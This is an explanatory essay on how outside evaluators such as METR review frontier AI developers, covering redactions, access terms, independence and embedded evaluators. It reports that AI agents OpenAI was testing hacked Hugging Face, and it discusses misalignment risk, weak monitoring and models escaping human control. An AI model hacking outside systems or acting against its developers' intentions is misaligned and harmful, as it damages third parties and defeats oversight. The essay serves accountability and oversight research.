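The main measure in the part that remained public was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic could argue from the public figures alone that not much had changed, and anyone more confident in METR's conclusion than those figures justify is relying on evidence they can't see.

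In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the report as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. He would have liked fewer redactions but found them acceptable if they were necessary to get the report at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be a good answer to the problem of dangerous information, since elected officials could read the full evidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors. It would also take the decision about who sees the evidence away from the company.

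### Can a competent body check in private?

The body must first be able to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* pointed out that an evaluator working with several developers might still unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. It recommended precautions common in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

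It is harder to make sure that the body sees enough to reach a sound conclusion. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report, so they could judge whether the company's argument made sense but couldn't check the facts in it.

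METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version couldn't judge whether those examples were as worrying as METR thought.

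The second case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report of 26 August, describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

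The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven agreed questions. OpenAI set the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. They could read what it had done but couldn't test whether it would do it again in a similar situation.

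OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Each transcript was extremely long, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The investigators used about $400,000 of free API credit.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page report, Fortune (2026) noted. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Someone who saw the two reports together might still assume that the investigators had confirmed the company's version.

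According to The Decoder, METR has since said that for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. Wijk and colleagues had many of the transcripts and could question staff, but had little else on this list.

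OpenAI had planned for only two days, but it invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data, and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. In just six days with real records, the three investigators learned far more than the rest of the world could have learned from the API. But the extra visits suggest that the original plan would have produced a noticeably worse report.

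Neither case involved a company trying to deceive its reviewers. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it acknowledged that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. For now, private checking works best with a company willing to have its mistakes found.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic doubt. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI investigation, the METR researcher argued that people had begun talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too early. An accountant can check a company's profits against agreed rules, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

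In the November assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. If the people who have seen the evidence can't agree on what it means, a verdict from one group is an informed opinion rather than an audit result.

### Can the public rely on the verdict?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) answered "No", arguing that METR was too small, wasn't really independent and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with people who work at those companies. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

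METR has never taken funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the frontier developers, though it does use a lot of free tokens, as it discloses on its website. It is stricter about funding than financial auditors, who are usually paid by the companies they audit.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review that found Anthropic's February risk report didn't support its own conclusion about automated AI research. METR released its original review alongside an updated one and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

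The November reviews contain a better example. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

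The public statement was true, or at least defensible, but misleading. Nobody could have discovered this through the API or by reading the public report more carefully. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

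The need for continued access can influence a reviewer, as money can. METR can do this work only if companies keep inviting it. In a footnote to the OpenAI report, Wijk and colleagues admitted they had been "consciously aware" that they might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate in future. This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. They were honest to disclose this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

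OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. The company allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, for intellectual property reasons. Their private report to OpenAI had quoted more than a hundred.

| Report, 2026 | What the reviewers could see | The company's rights over the text | What the reviewers disclosed about redactions |
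|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | Transcripts, messages and staff, over six days | To redact non-public information, except the broad scope and terms | Nothing important removed, except where the text noted it |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | To veto publication or redact any part | No redactions |
| Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data and interviews, over eleven weeks | To redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

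Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power. It removed the most from the November assessment, for which it had given METR the most access. An unredacted report may mean only that the reviewers saw little worth hiding, so it would be a mistake to rank reports by how little the company cut.

A METR verdict against a developer deserves more weight than one in the developer's favour. METR has social and practical reasons to stay on good terms with developers, so it is unlikely to criticise them without cause. When it agrees with them, readers who can't see the evidence have less reason to trust its verdict.

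### European rules, common standards and embedded evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses some of the developer's powers. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. *Expanding External Access* notes that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which leaves companies considerable discretion. A separate standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access", but doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary.

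The paper's three levels of access are more precise, but they describe what an evaluator can see, not how much assurance the result should give a reader. An evaluator with the deepest access might have been chosen by the developer and have signed away the right to publish, while one with only black-box access might publish every prompt and answer for anyone to check. A useful scale of assurance would also have to grade the evaluator's independence and freedom to publish.

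Evaluators can already disclose more about the terms they work under. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal by Leon Staufer and others for "audit cards", which would record the type of access behind each evaluation in a standard form. METR now puts a redaction statement at the top of its reports, including the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such statements place almost no burden on a company and help readers see when to be careful.

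Anthropic has gone furthest in placing evaluators inside the company. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that in October the company gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it has no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

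Embedded evaluators have time to follow up surprising results and are harder to keep away from awkward subjects. But they work every day beside the people they are assessing, which worsens the problem of social ties. The lack of a veto also doesn't prevent redaction, as the November assessment showed.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. ARC had made the same comparison to the NTIA in 2023. But bank supervisors work for a regulator, and a bank can't remove them. Gyges thought this difference was decisive, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The draft SAFE AI Act would remove the difference by putting government evaluators inside AI companies.

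Goyal and colleagues describe a range of options. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have a lot of access, and at the other, many independent auditors have little. A country could have both. Embedded evaluators could identify claims that look doubtful, and independent researchers with a safe harbour could test what can be tested from outside and publish the results in full.

The law currently requires little of this, even after a serious incident. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them narrowly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Goyal and colleagues found that the hacking of Hugging Face didn't trigger the requirement. The only outside investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to it.
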